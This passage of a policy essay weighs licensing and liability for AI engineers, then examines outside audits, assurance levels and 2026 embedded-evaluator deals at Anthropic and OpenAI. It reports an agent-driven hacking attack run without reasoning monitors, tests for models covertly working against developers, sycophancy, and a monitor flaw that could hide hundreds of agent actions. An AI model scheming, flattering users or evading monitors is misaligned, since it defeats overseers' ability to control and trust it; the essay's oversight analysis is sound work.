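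Applicants would have to show they were competent. Sharma also wants AI degrees to cover safety, security and ethics, which few now require. The board and professional associations would then write technical and ethical standards for different uses of AI. She considers the ACM's code and NIST's work on standards "threadbare" compared with American psychiatrists' diagnostic manual. Thousands of experts spent six years on the manual's fifth edition. AI engineers would have to work faster on any rule that new models would soon make obsolete.

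Colleagues or members of the public could complain about an engineer to the licensing board, which would investigate, hold a hearing in serious cases and allow an appeal. Its penalties would range from censure, fines and extra training to suspension or loss of the licence, so unlike the ACM, it could end someone's career in commercial AI.

### Why Sharma would license individuals

Sharma blames harmful AI on engineers who lack the skill to build safer systems or whose employers tell them not to. Her main example of insufficient skill is the rush to build AI tools for COVID-19. Developers produced hundreds within months, and some went from design to hospital use in four weeks. Researchers examined 62 models that diagnosed the disease or predicted its course from chest scans and found none fit for clinical use.

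Engineers choose the training data, label it, select the tests and decide which errors matter most. For a tool that picks out patients for a nurse to call, they must weigh false alarms against missed cases. By the time a regulator sees the product, these choices are hard to find and even harder to reverse. Sharma also fears that licensing companies or models would strengthen the largest firms. An engineer with a personal licence could leave a large developer, keep the licence and use it to reassure investors in a start-up.

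The COVID tools suggest a lack of skill, which education and exams could reduce. In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, OpenAI's staff were highly skilled, but they ran a hacking test without the company's reasoning monitors and let it continue after an alert. A licence would have helped only if someone had recognised the danger and used the licence as grounds for refusing to go on. Sharma compares this to a doctor who can refuse a hospital's order to see twice as many patients if obeying would mean malpractice.

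Such refusals depend on a clear rule. Suppose a company needs one licensed engineer to approve a release and has 20 to choose from. If each has an independent 90% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one will approve is still 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). Under a rule such as "no hacking tests without monitoring", nearly all of them would give the same answer. A general duty to protect the public would leave each to make a separate judgement, so the company could keep asking until one approved.

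### One injury under three rules

A hospital's chatbot tells a patient to take her blood thinner on the morning of an operation. The advice is wrong, she bleeds badly, and she sues the chatbot's supplier. The supplier's engineers could have added a check that compared every answer about medicines with the hospital's instructions. The check would have cost $60,000 a year and prevented one such injury every two years. Each injury costs $400,000 on average.

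Under ordinary negligence, the court asks whether the supplier took reasonable care, often by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Here the check costs $60,000 a year and prevents an average of $200,000 in harm, so a jury could easily find the supplier careless, even if no other supplier used such a check.

Malpractice law judges professionals by customary care instead of reasonable care. Experts testify about what competent members of the profession normally do, and the jury cannot find the custom itself unreasonable. Following the practice of a respected minority also meets the standard. If competent AI engineers normally leave out a safety check, a patient harmed by the omission loses the case, even if the check would have cost little.

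Under strict liability, the supplier pays because its product caused the injury. The patient doesn't have to show what a careful engineer would have done.

| What happened | Ordinary negligence | Professional malpractice | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineers left out a check that was customary and worth its cost | Supplier pays | Supplier pays | Supplier pays |
| They left out a check that was worth its cost, but so does the rest of the profession | Supplier pays | Supplier does not pay | Supplier pays |
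| They left out a customary check that cost more than the harm it would prevent | Supplier probably does not pay | Supplier pays | Supplier pays |
| They made every reasonable and customary check, and the chatbot still erred | Supplier does not pay | Supplier does not pay | Supplier pays |

A professional standard can be looser or stricter than ordinary negligence, depending on the profession's habits. Bryan Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, stresses this point in *AI Malpractice* (2024) because many people assume that professionals owe a higher standard of care.

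Sharma wants individual engineers to be liable as well as companies. She argues that judging engineers by their profession's customary care would protect diligent ones from hostile juries, especially while experts still disagree about the best methods. Malpractice liability would also protect people who have no contract with the engineer, such as a patient, because professionals can't use a contract to escape malpractice liability to third parties. Employers would probably pay for the engineers' insurance, which would give managers a reason not to demand careless work.

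Strict liability doesn't necessarily lead to more precautions than negligence does. A supplier that expects to pay $200,000 a year for injuries will spend $60,000 on a safety check to prevent them, but not $300,000. Under strict liability, however, the supplier also pays for errors nobody could reasonably have prevented, so it has to consider whether the product is worth selling at all. Strict liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

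Under all three rules, the patient must show that the advice caused her bleeding. A chat log records what the chatbot told her, but not whether she took the tablet. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, a theoretical analysis, explains that the law can make an AI's developer pay for the AI's mistakes alone if records separate those mistakes from the patient's own actions and the natural course of a disease. Otherwise, the payments that encourage the developer to be careful also cover patients who ignored good advice. Sharma's standards could require engineers to document their decisions, as doctors keep notes of consultations. Those documents would help the patient find out what went wrong during development, though they wouldn't show whether she followed the advice.

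The result could also change if a nurse had read the chatbot's answer and passed it on. *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* explains that in product liability cases, a skilled professional who stands between the maker and the user can break the chain of causation. Suppliers therefore have an incentive to insist that a nurse approve every answer, even if they know nurses won't have time to check each one properly.

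### Strict liability first, professional judgement later

Choi would apply the professional standard only to work that meets three conditions: the science is uncertain, so practitioners have to use their judgement; some bad outcomes are unavoidable even when practitioners are competent; and society needs the service anyway. Surgery is a good example, since some patients die under excellent surgeons, a jury might be too quick to blame the surgeon, and people still need operations.

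Choi thinks ordinary software development meets these conditions, but he is less sure about AI. Engineers who train a neural network choose its structure, data and settings, often by trial and error. Still, they mostly reuse what has worked before, and the training runs automatically. They can also measure how well the model does on data it hasn't seen. Conventional software is less orderly, because a single faulty line can cause a failure anywhere. Choi therefore expects experts to agree on more and more aspects of AI work, which would let courts apply the ordinary standard of reasonable care to it.

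That expectation seems sounder for a program that classifies X-rays than for generative AI. An X-ray either shows a fracture or doesn't, but thousands of different replies to a patient's question might be acceptable. Choi acknowledges that systems that produce something new are much harder and more expensive to test.

Choi also doubted in 2024 that AI had become essential, and compared it with early aviation. In 1938 the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law on injuries, classed flying as ultrahazardous because pilots could not control aircraft as reliably as drivers controlled cars, crashes did serious harm, and flying was neither common nor essential. Operators had to pay for damage however careful they had been, but this strict liability faded as flying became safer and more common. Choi wants AI to follow a similar path, with strict liability first and a professional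 standard later for questions that still require judgement. A review of his article, published in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend one another's work, also favours strict liability in the near term.

AI is far more common now than when Choi wrote, but that doesn't make it essential. If the hospital turns off its chatbot, patients can call a nurse, unless the hospital has dismissed the nurses who used to answer the phone. In that case, patients may have no good alternative, and the chatbot is closer to essential. Its supplier could then qualify for a more lenient rule partly because the hospital had removed the safer option. Courts would need to consider why people depend on a service as well as how much.

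Choi and Sharma disagree about whether AI engineers must be licensed before courts will hold them liable for malpractice. Sharma argues that courts will not apply the customary standard to an occupation without licences and enforceable rules. A federal court gave much the same reason in 1992 in a dispute between a computer company and a hospital. Choi considers licences neither necessary nor sufficient, because courts applied malpractice law to doctors when medical education was still poor and doctors were fighting among themselves. The 1992 decision supports Sharma's prediction, but Choi's history shows that judges could decide differently. Strict liability avoids the dispute because a legislature could introduce it before AI engineers organise as a profession.

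### The earlier attempt to license software engineers

In 1998 Texas became the first American state to license software engineers. The ACM's council announced its opposition the next year. In 2000 the ACM withdrew from a joint effort with the IEEE Computer Society to define what software engineers should know, because that work had become closely linked to licensing.

The ACM thought a licence was premature and would not make software more reliable. There was no agreed body of knowledge that could assure the public of an engineer's competence, so a licence might create false confidence. The existing licence for engineers was also a poor fit because candidates first had to pass a general exam that included subjects such as chemistry and mechanics, which most programmers had never needed.

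Supporters continued without the ACM, and in 2013 the national council of state engineering boards introduced a professional exam in software engineering. The exam had 81 candidates over its first five sittings, in a country with more than a million software developers. The council dropped it after April 2019.

The figure of 81 is weak evidence about a compulsory licence, because few programmers had any reason to take the exam. Most states exempt engineers who work on their employer's own products, and software companies rarely asked for the qualification. The low figure does show that employers and customers saw little value in it, even after decades of expensive software failures. Sharma's licence would also have to end the exemption for in-house engineers, since most people who train large models work in-house. Technology companies would surely fight to keep the exemption.

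In *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier saw the appeal of Sharma's idea, but wrote that licensing "never seemed feasible" and that he wasn't sure it was feasible now. He didn't explain why. The American history suggests that getting legislators to require an exam is harder than writing one.

### Does licensing improve the work?

Sharma relies heavily on the history of medicine. In the mid-1800s, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and some surgeons probed wounds with unwashed hands. Licences, longer courses and entrance exams helped change this. But doctors also learned about bacteria in the same period, so this history alone can't show how much of the improvement came from licensing.

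Early laws on midwives provide a better test, because American states and cities introduced them at different times between 1900 and 1940. The economists Mark Anderson, Ryan Brown, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees compared the change in maternal deaths where a law took effect with the change in places that had not yet introduced one. They found that requiring a licence reduced maternal mortality by about 7%. At a rate of 700 deaths per 100,000 births, typical early in the period, that would mean about 49 fewer deaths per 100,000 births.

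Studies of more recent licensing are less encouraging. Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle compared the teeth of new US Air Force recruits from states with stricter and looser rules for dentists. Prices were higher in the stricter states, but recruits' teeth were no healthier. Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied an online platform where people hire plumbers, painters and other tradespeople. Where licensing was stricter, there was less competition and prices were higher, but customers were no more satisfied with the work.

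These results are consistent with the midwifery study. Many early midwives had no formal training, and simple hygiene could save lives, so even a basic requirement could make a large difference. The study of dentists compared strict licensing with somewhat looser licensing, rather than with no licensing. Customer ratings also miss rare dangers, since a homeowner may give five stars to an electrician whose wiring starts a fire three years later.

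As in early midwifery, customers of AI engineers can't easily judge the work, and the harm can be severe. But AI engineering has few precautions as simple and effective as handwashing. A licence could plausibly help if it made engineers do things that clearly work, such as keeping test questions out of the training data. If it mainly required a longer degree, the dental study would be the better guide to its effects.

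### Objections to a licence for AI

The ACM's objection from 2000, that no agreed body of knowledge exists, applies even more strongly to AI. Sharma replies that medicine, law and accounting are also partly arts, and that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work. A profession can forbid the worst practices while its members argue about the best ones. This is a good argument for standards but a weaker one for licensing, because legislators could forbid a bad practice directly and penalise any company that used it, without examining thousands of engineers.

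Large teams create another problem, because hundreds of people may contribute to a model and each can blame someone else. Sharma's solution draws on the 1981 collapse of a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The engineer argued that someone else was responsible for the faulty part, but a committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would apply the same rule to AI, so the person who gave final approval would answer for everything from the choice of data to the red teaming.

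Requiring a licensed engineer to approve a model's release would make responsibility clear, but the engineer could personally check only a small part of a large model. A sensible engineer would demand signed statements from the people in charge of data, testing and security, and refuse approval if one was missing. The rule would be most useful if it gave the engineer a right to see the evidence and enough time to read it, because otherwise the company would mainly be choosing in advance whom to blame.

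Companies could avoid a licensing requirement by moving work abroad. A federal licence would prevent them from choosing the state with the weakest rules, but an American rule can't control who trains a model in another country. Congress could instead apply the requirement to sales, so that a company selling a model to American hospitals, for example, would need a licensed engineer to approve it, wherever its staff worked. That would not stop individuals from downloading an unapproved foreign model and running it themselves.

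The exemption for open source leaves a similar gap. A licence that applies only to commercial work would not help the victims of fake-nude tools built on openly released models. Sharma suggests that the profession could forbid its members to release the weights of highly capable models, which would prevent Meta from ordering its engineers to do so. This ban would bind a company's employees but not volunteers, who would be exempt. The board would also have to decide how to treat a company that gives a model away and makes money from related services.

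Economists' usual complaint about licensing is that members of an occupation use it to keep out competitors. Sharma accepts that this happens. American cosmetologists need, on average, about ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She argues that critics generalise from such cases, and that even harsh critics support licences where customers can't judge the quality of a service. She also suggests several protections:

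- The board would have as many members from outside the profession as practising engineers.
- The government would fund the board properly and make its disciplinary process more open, because understaffed medical boards have been too lenient.
- A separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could enforce the standards.
- Antitrust law would limit the board's power to exclude competitors.

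The last protection is less secure than it looks. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that North Carolina's state dental board, which practising dentists controlled, could face an antitrust claim for trying to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth. But antitrust law generally doesn't apply to federal agencies, so Congress would have to write a similar limit into the law creating Sharma's federal board.

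AI systems now write much of the code at AI companies. This weakens her claim that individual engineers make the important design choices, because an engineer may only set a goal and accept the result. But it also makes the remaining human decisions more important, particularly the decision to approve a system for release. A licence for people who approve releases would be easier to defend than one for everybody who writes code, and it would affect far fewer people. Courts would still have trouble identifying customary care if the normal way of checking AI-written code changed every few months.

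### Oaths, certificates and registers

Governments and professional bodies could choose something milder than a licence.

| Form | What an engineer has to do | Can others do the work without it? | Usual worst sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oath | Make a public promise | Yes | None |
| Voluntary certification | Pass an exam or assessment | Yes | Loss of the certificate |
| Professional registration | Show competence, follow a code and keep up with the field | Yes, unless an employer or customer insists on it | Removal from the register |
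| Licence | Meet legal requirements and follow the profession's rules | No | Loss of the right to do the work |

Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago, proposes a "Hinton Oath", named after AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say* (2025). Some of its promises are strict. Engineers would swear not to create tools that people cannot oversee, control or reverse. Taken literally, this forbids releasing a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. They would also swear not to build systems designed to deceive, including false personas, which would have prohibited the invented identities in the Zurich experiment. But a promise to improve human life would constrain very few engineers, because most believe they already do.

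Suskind offers the oath's wording as a starting point for people who know the field better. An oath is easy to introduce and may start useful arguments, but by itself it gives an engineer little protection against an employer. Oaths can be combined with sanctions, as in the Netherlands, where bank employees have had to take an oath and follow a code of conduct since 2015, and a disciplinary body can fine them or temporarily ban them from banking.

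Voluntary certificates test knowledge as well as good intentions. The IEEE Computer Society introduced one for experienced software developers in 2002, but it never became a standard job requirement. Cloud companies now sell certificates in their own AI tools. These can show that someone knows how to use a product, but they are much weaker evidence of the judgement needed to delay a dangerous release.

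BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT (formerly the British Computer Society), wants everyone in a high-stakes AI role to be a registered professional who meets independent standards of competence, ethics and accountability. It has pointed to the Post Office scandal, in which hundreds of British branch managers were convicted after faulty accounting software showed money missing. BCS earns fees from the people it registers, so it has a financial interest in the outcome.

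Registration alone is as easy to ignore as the ACM's code, but customers could change that without new legislation. A hospital could require its supplier to name a registered engineer who approves every major change to the chatbot, and refuse any version without that approval. If all public hospitals did this, a supplier that wanted their business would have to employ such engineers and listen to them.

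Hospitals could then compare serious errors before and after the requirement, which would be better evidence than a comparison between medicine and AI. A simple comparison of suppliers with and without registered engineers could be misleading, because the more careful suppliers would probably register their staff first. Hospitals would also need access to suppliers' test records. Otherwise, if an engineer approved a chatbot that had failed its tests, neither the hospital nor BCS would be likely to find out.

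## Independent audits and evaluators inside companies

An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. An outside tester who receives a finished model can measure how often it gives dangerous advice. An auditor can also ask who saw that result, what they did about it, and whether the company ran the same test on the versions its own staff use.

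OpenAI describes three forms of outside testing: independent evaluations of dangerous abilities, reviews of the company's methods for measuring risk, and sessions in which specialists try a model on tasks from their own field. The first and third test only the model. A review of methods is closer to an audit, but a company can have a sound method and fail to use it. Testing the model would not have revealed that OpenAI's reasoning monitors were off before the Hugging Face attack, but someone with access to the evaluation's settings could have seen it.

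Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often receive limited access to a model, limited information and little time, so their results are less rigorous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

### What an auditor would examine

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits that cover four categories of risk. In each category, the auditor would check whether the company's claims are true, then compare what the company does with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The claims in this table are illustrations.

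| Category | Example of harm | A claim that an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Someone uses the model in a cyberattack | Filters stop as many hacking requests as the system card states |
| Unintended behaviour | The model gives false medical information, or an agent pursues the wrong goal | Staff investigate every serious failure before release |
| Information security | A thief copies the model or users' data | Only a short list of people can download the weights |
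| Social effects that emerge with use | Users become addicted, or the model helps them harm themselves | The company tracks such conversations and acts on them |

The last category goes beyond most company safety frameworks, which concentrate on catastrophes. Auditors with this scope could have asked OpenAI in early 2025 how it tested for sycophancy.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, because risk arises from the combination of software, computing hardware and how people make decisions. For example, a company's public model may refuse every hacking request while its researchers run an unfiltered copy on a poorly isolated network. A tester who saw only the public version would report its behavior accurately but give a misleading impression of the company. An individual audit may examine a single part, but the audits together should cover everything.

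The proposal's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which test AI systems and would gain from a larger market for audits. They also know from experience which kinds of access companies tend to refuse.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits range from a week examining a model to a long investigation of a whole company, and a hospital can't tell from the word "audit" alone which kind its supplier has had. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

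| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best that outside assessors get at present | Much of the information the company supplies | Mainly how a particular system behaves | Starting point for frontier AI in general |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information | Less of what the company says | A broader view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
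| AAL-3 | More again, in proportion to the assurance sought | Fewer assumptions | A view of all the relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to uncover serious deception | Nothing that could conceal such deception | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

If a developer claims that monitoring software watches every agent it runs, the auditor in a low-level audit might accept the company's list of agents and test the monitors on some of them. In a higher-level audit, the auditor might also compare the list with records of computing use and ask engineers whether anything was missing. To rule out serious deception, the auditor would have to know that the records were complete and that nobody was running agents on machines outside the company's accounts. Brundage and colleagues want companies, governments and philanthropists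 to fund research and trials that would make such checks possible.

AAL-1 is a modest baseline because it matches the best current practice, but it would still be a large change for a developer that now gives outsiders no access.

### When a finding lapses

An audit can go out of date when the model or its use changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may happen within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

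An auditor might conclude in March that a developer would notice if an agent broke out of a test. That conclusion depends on monitors covering every test and somebody always being on call. If a team starts a test without the monitors in May, the finding lapses that day, even if the next audit isn't due until the following March. Customers should stop relying on it until the auditor has checked again.

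A finding that depends on many assumptions won't stay valid for long. If it depends on ten assumptions, and each has an independent 5% chance of failing in any month, the finding has a 60% chance of still being valid after one month (0.95¹⁰) and a 21% chance after three. Auditors could make a finding last longer by claiming less, but it might then be less useful. For example, the finding that a company had a working alert system on 1 March depends on hardly any assumptions, but it is of little use in May.

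The developer will usually be the first to know that an assumption behind an audit has failed. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review slow-changing matters such as governance at intervals, return after a major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor whatever changes fastest. Without that software, auditors would depend on the company to report that its own favorable result no longer applied.

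### The arrangements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all frontier developers to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. These evaluators would work inside a company, check that it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and assess its models. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same.

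Anthropic's first partner in embedded evaluation was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promised the evaluators access comparable to an employee's, letting them see models during training and decisions about their release. It also acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

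In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Instead, it would let evaluators see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News adds in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

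OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length:

- Apollo Research will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. It will test four claims: that training didn't encourage this, that strong tests don't bring it out, that the models haven't tried it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it.
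- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests missed. A second assessment, of monitoring, still awaits agreement on its scope.
- Transluce will judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor training runs and correct faults.

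| Arrangement | Access | Duration | Funding | Right to publish | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of the company's risk staff, with three exclusions | Ongoing, under Amodei's proposal | METR's own | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto | Narrow categories, which METR can question publicly |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's, as first announced | Investment planned over five years | Anthropic pays | Probably needs approval at first | Unsettled |
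| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed models, periods and questions; staff whom OpenAI selects | Four months | Unclear | Two reports | OpenAI can request them, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Models and records from one training run | Unclear | METR's own | Yes | OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, tests and results | Six weeks, with about eight more planned in 2027 | Unclear | Yes, except results on internal-only models | OpenAI removes confidential information |
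| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access", not further defined | Unclear | Unclear | Some findings; it reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI removes confidential information |

Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer these publication rights from the start. As late as 5 October, both wanted strict editorial control, according to sources cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets*. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, and a week later it announced that it couldn't veto METR's findings. Anthropic said it was inaccurate to describe it as seeking significant control in all its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

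Until then, developers had normally controlled what evaluators could disclose. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information, then approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

Anthropic now plans three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, and those in the top tier also get employee-like access. CNA reports that METR is in the top tier and that SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

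Accenture's position is less certain. CNA reported in October that Anthropic's partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage and gave them more limited access and publication rights, less than the company had promised in September. Anthropic also reserves the right to approve reports from evaluators it hasn't worked with before.

Accenture also sells Anthropic's technology. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* describes a multiyear partnership under which a group of 30,000 people would train on Claude to help clients use it, and a security product that runs on Claude. A damaging report on Claude could therefore cost Accenture sales. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 researchers signed a letter on the day of the announcement, arguing that embedded evaluators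 should have no other significant business with frontier developers. Accenture does not meet that condition. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

### What Apollo may publish about conversations with staff

Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless it establishes it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

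For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a manager asked the team to ignore a certain kind of alert. If the alert system's logs show that the team began closing those alerts unread, Apollo can publish what the logs show. If the manager gave the instruction verbally and the logs are ambiguous, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for this rule. Employees can be wrong or know only part of a story, and readers may mistake one person's impression for the company's position. A formal statement also commits the company in a way that an engineer's remark doesn't. A refusal could itself reveal information if Apollo described the subject clearly enough.

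Auditors interview staff partly to learn what the records leave out, such as pressure to finish on time. If auditors ask the company to confirm an employee's account, managers learn what was said. When only a few people knew about an instruction, managers could easily guess who mentioned it. Employees who remember the October dismissals may therefore keep quiet. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews.

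Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI also selects the staff Apollo can interview. Suppose 200 people worked on a training run and ten of them know about a problem. If Apollo chose 20 people at random, it would have about a 66% chance of meeting at least one of the ten. If OpenAI chose the 20, the chance could be zero, even if everyone Apollo met answered honestly. This could happen unintentionally, for example if a manager picked the most senior or most articulate people.

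OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable, but Apollo can't easily check the reason for withholding a document it hasn't seen. An evaluator who has read the full text can judge such reasons more easily. In its 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI, METR saw what the company had removed and could tell the public that the redactions were justified on balance.

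### Has OpenAI kept Altman's pledge?

OpenAI presents the four agreements as a first phase and as support for its commitments under the White House accord. It says assessors will receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It also says that the industry has no standard terms for embedded assessments and that it developed its own with the assessors' input.

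Critics compare these terms with what Altman promised in September. thezvi welcomes the assessments but concludes that they fall well short of employee-level access. The assessments are short pilots, the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the research teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the magazine's criticism. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

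Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, says he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised continued, employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni is in dispute with the company, but his account fits the terms OpenAI later published.

OpenAI has not kept the pledge so far. An employee studying a training run doesn't need to agree in advance which periods to ask about, or wait for the company to choose which colleagues will answer. Altman can still keep the pledge, because he set no date in the terms his critics quote, and OpenAI plans longer engagements. Transluce's follow-up in early 2027 would be a useful sign, since it should cover how test results affect release decisions.

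### Placing the arrangements on the scale

Brundage and colleagues published their levels before any of these agreements existed, so placing the agreements on the scale is a matter of judgement.

METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2. Its staff can look for information themselves instead of waiting for the company to supply it, and they can report on incidents and practices as well as models. Whether the work reaches AAL-2 will depend on how much of the company six people can examine.

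Apollo's assessment looks like AAL-1 with some features of AAL-2. It covers training and internal use, which few outsiders have examined, but Apollo has to trust OpenAI's choice of staff and documents. METR's and Transluce's work at OpenAI is closer to plain AAL-1, because METR will examine one training run and Transluce one set of tests. Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it is hardly an audit, because it is mainly a service to the people who build them.

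Accenture could reach AAL-2 if it gets the access that Anthropic announced in September. Accenture's commercial ties would still make its conclusions less convincing, because deep access helps the public only if the auditor is willing to report what it finds. No arrangement comes near AAL-3, since either company could withhold something important and the evaluators might never know.

### What the evaluators have found

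OpenAI's new assessments are too recent to have produced results. If Apollo began when it signed, its four months will end in mid-March 2027. An earlier pilot at OpenAI and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have produced results.

In the OpenAI pilot, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors the company's agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

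The terms were stricter than November's. OpenAI's staff accompanied both researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't disclose what the company had redacted. Apollo will at least be able to explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

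METR's reviews of Anthropic show that an evaluator can publicly disagree with a developer. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the danger of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) examined the argument using non-public material and did not think the report adequately supported it. This judgment was about the report's argument and doesn't mean METR found the danger to be high.

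The August report led to a more specific disagreement over how Anthropic described its research speedup. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic said an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

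The difference matters because doubled progress is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research. In the earlier example, where doubled progress multiplied the effective scale of training by 81 in a year, a factor of 1.97 would multiply it by about 76. These are practically the same, and probably nobody can measure the pace of research finely enough to distinguish them. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so its public wording was defensible. But that wording left out how close the estimate was to the threshold. Readers would not have learned this without an evaluator who had seen the private version, and they still have to trust METR's account of much of the evidence.

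METR published that review on 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access. METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's reports for a year, so the result is better evidence for letting evaluators read the full text than for placing them inside the company.

### Six people in a large company

Anthropic had about 3,000 employees in December 2025 (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*), or 500 for each of METR's six evaluators, and it has probably grown since. If one employee in ten wrote a safety-relevant document each day, the evaluators would receive 300 a day, or 50 each. At ten minutes per document, each evaluator would need more than eight hours a day just to read them.

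"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares METR's six-person team to the inspectors regulators station in large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's team to report real problems in the areas it has time to examine and to miss others. That is a good reason to read its first reports as results from a sample, but a weaker reason to dismiss them, because auditors in every field work from samples and METR can choose many of its own.

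Evaluators can use AI to get through more material, but the quality of the analysis suffers somewhat. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so many records that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt, one of the three, said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Such tools might also overlook misconduct by a similar model.

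A shortage of people may limit evaluation more than a shortage of money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. If employing one evaluator costs $500,000 a year, including computing, that would pay for 142 person-years of work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. At the same cost per person, $2 billion would pay for 800 people for all five years. Some of the money will go to other things, and Accenture will also work with other developers, but Accenture, the evaluator with the closest commercial ties to Anthropic, could still end up with far more staff than METR, which covers its own costs.

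### The case against wide access

Anyone with access to a developer's secrets could lose or sell them, and the companies worry most that evaluators will take what they learn to a competitor. According to The Indian Express, the companies and evaluators have discussed having employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Having observers would discourage staff from speaking freely, because a colleague would be listening. Barring evaluators from working at two laboratories would force METR to keep separate teams for Anthropic and OpenAI, which would strain its capacity further.

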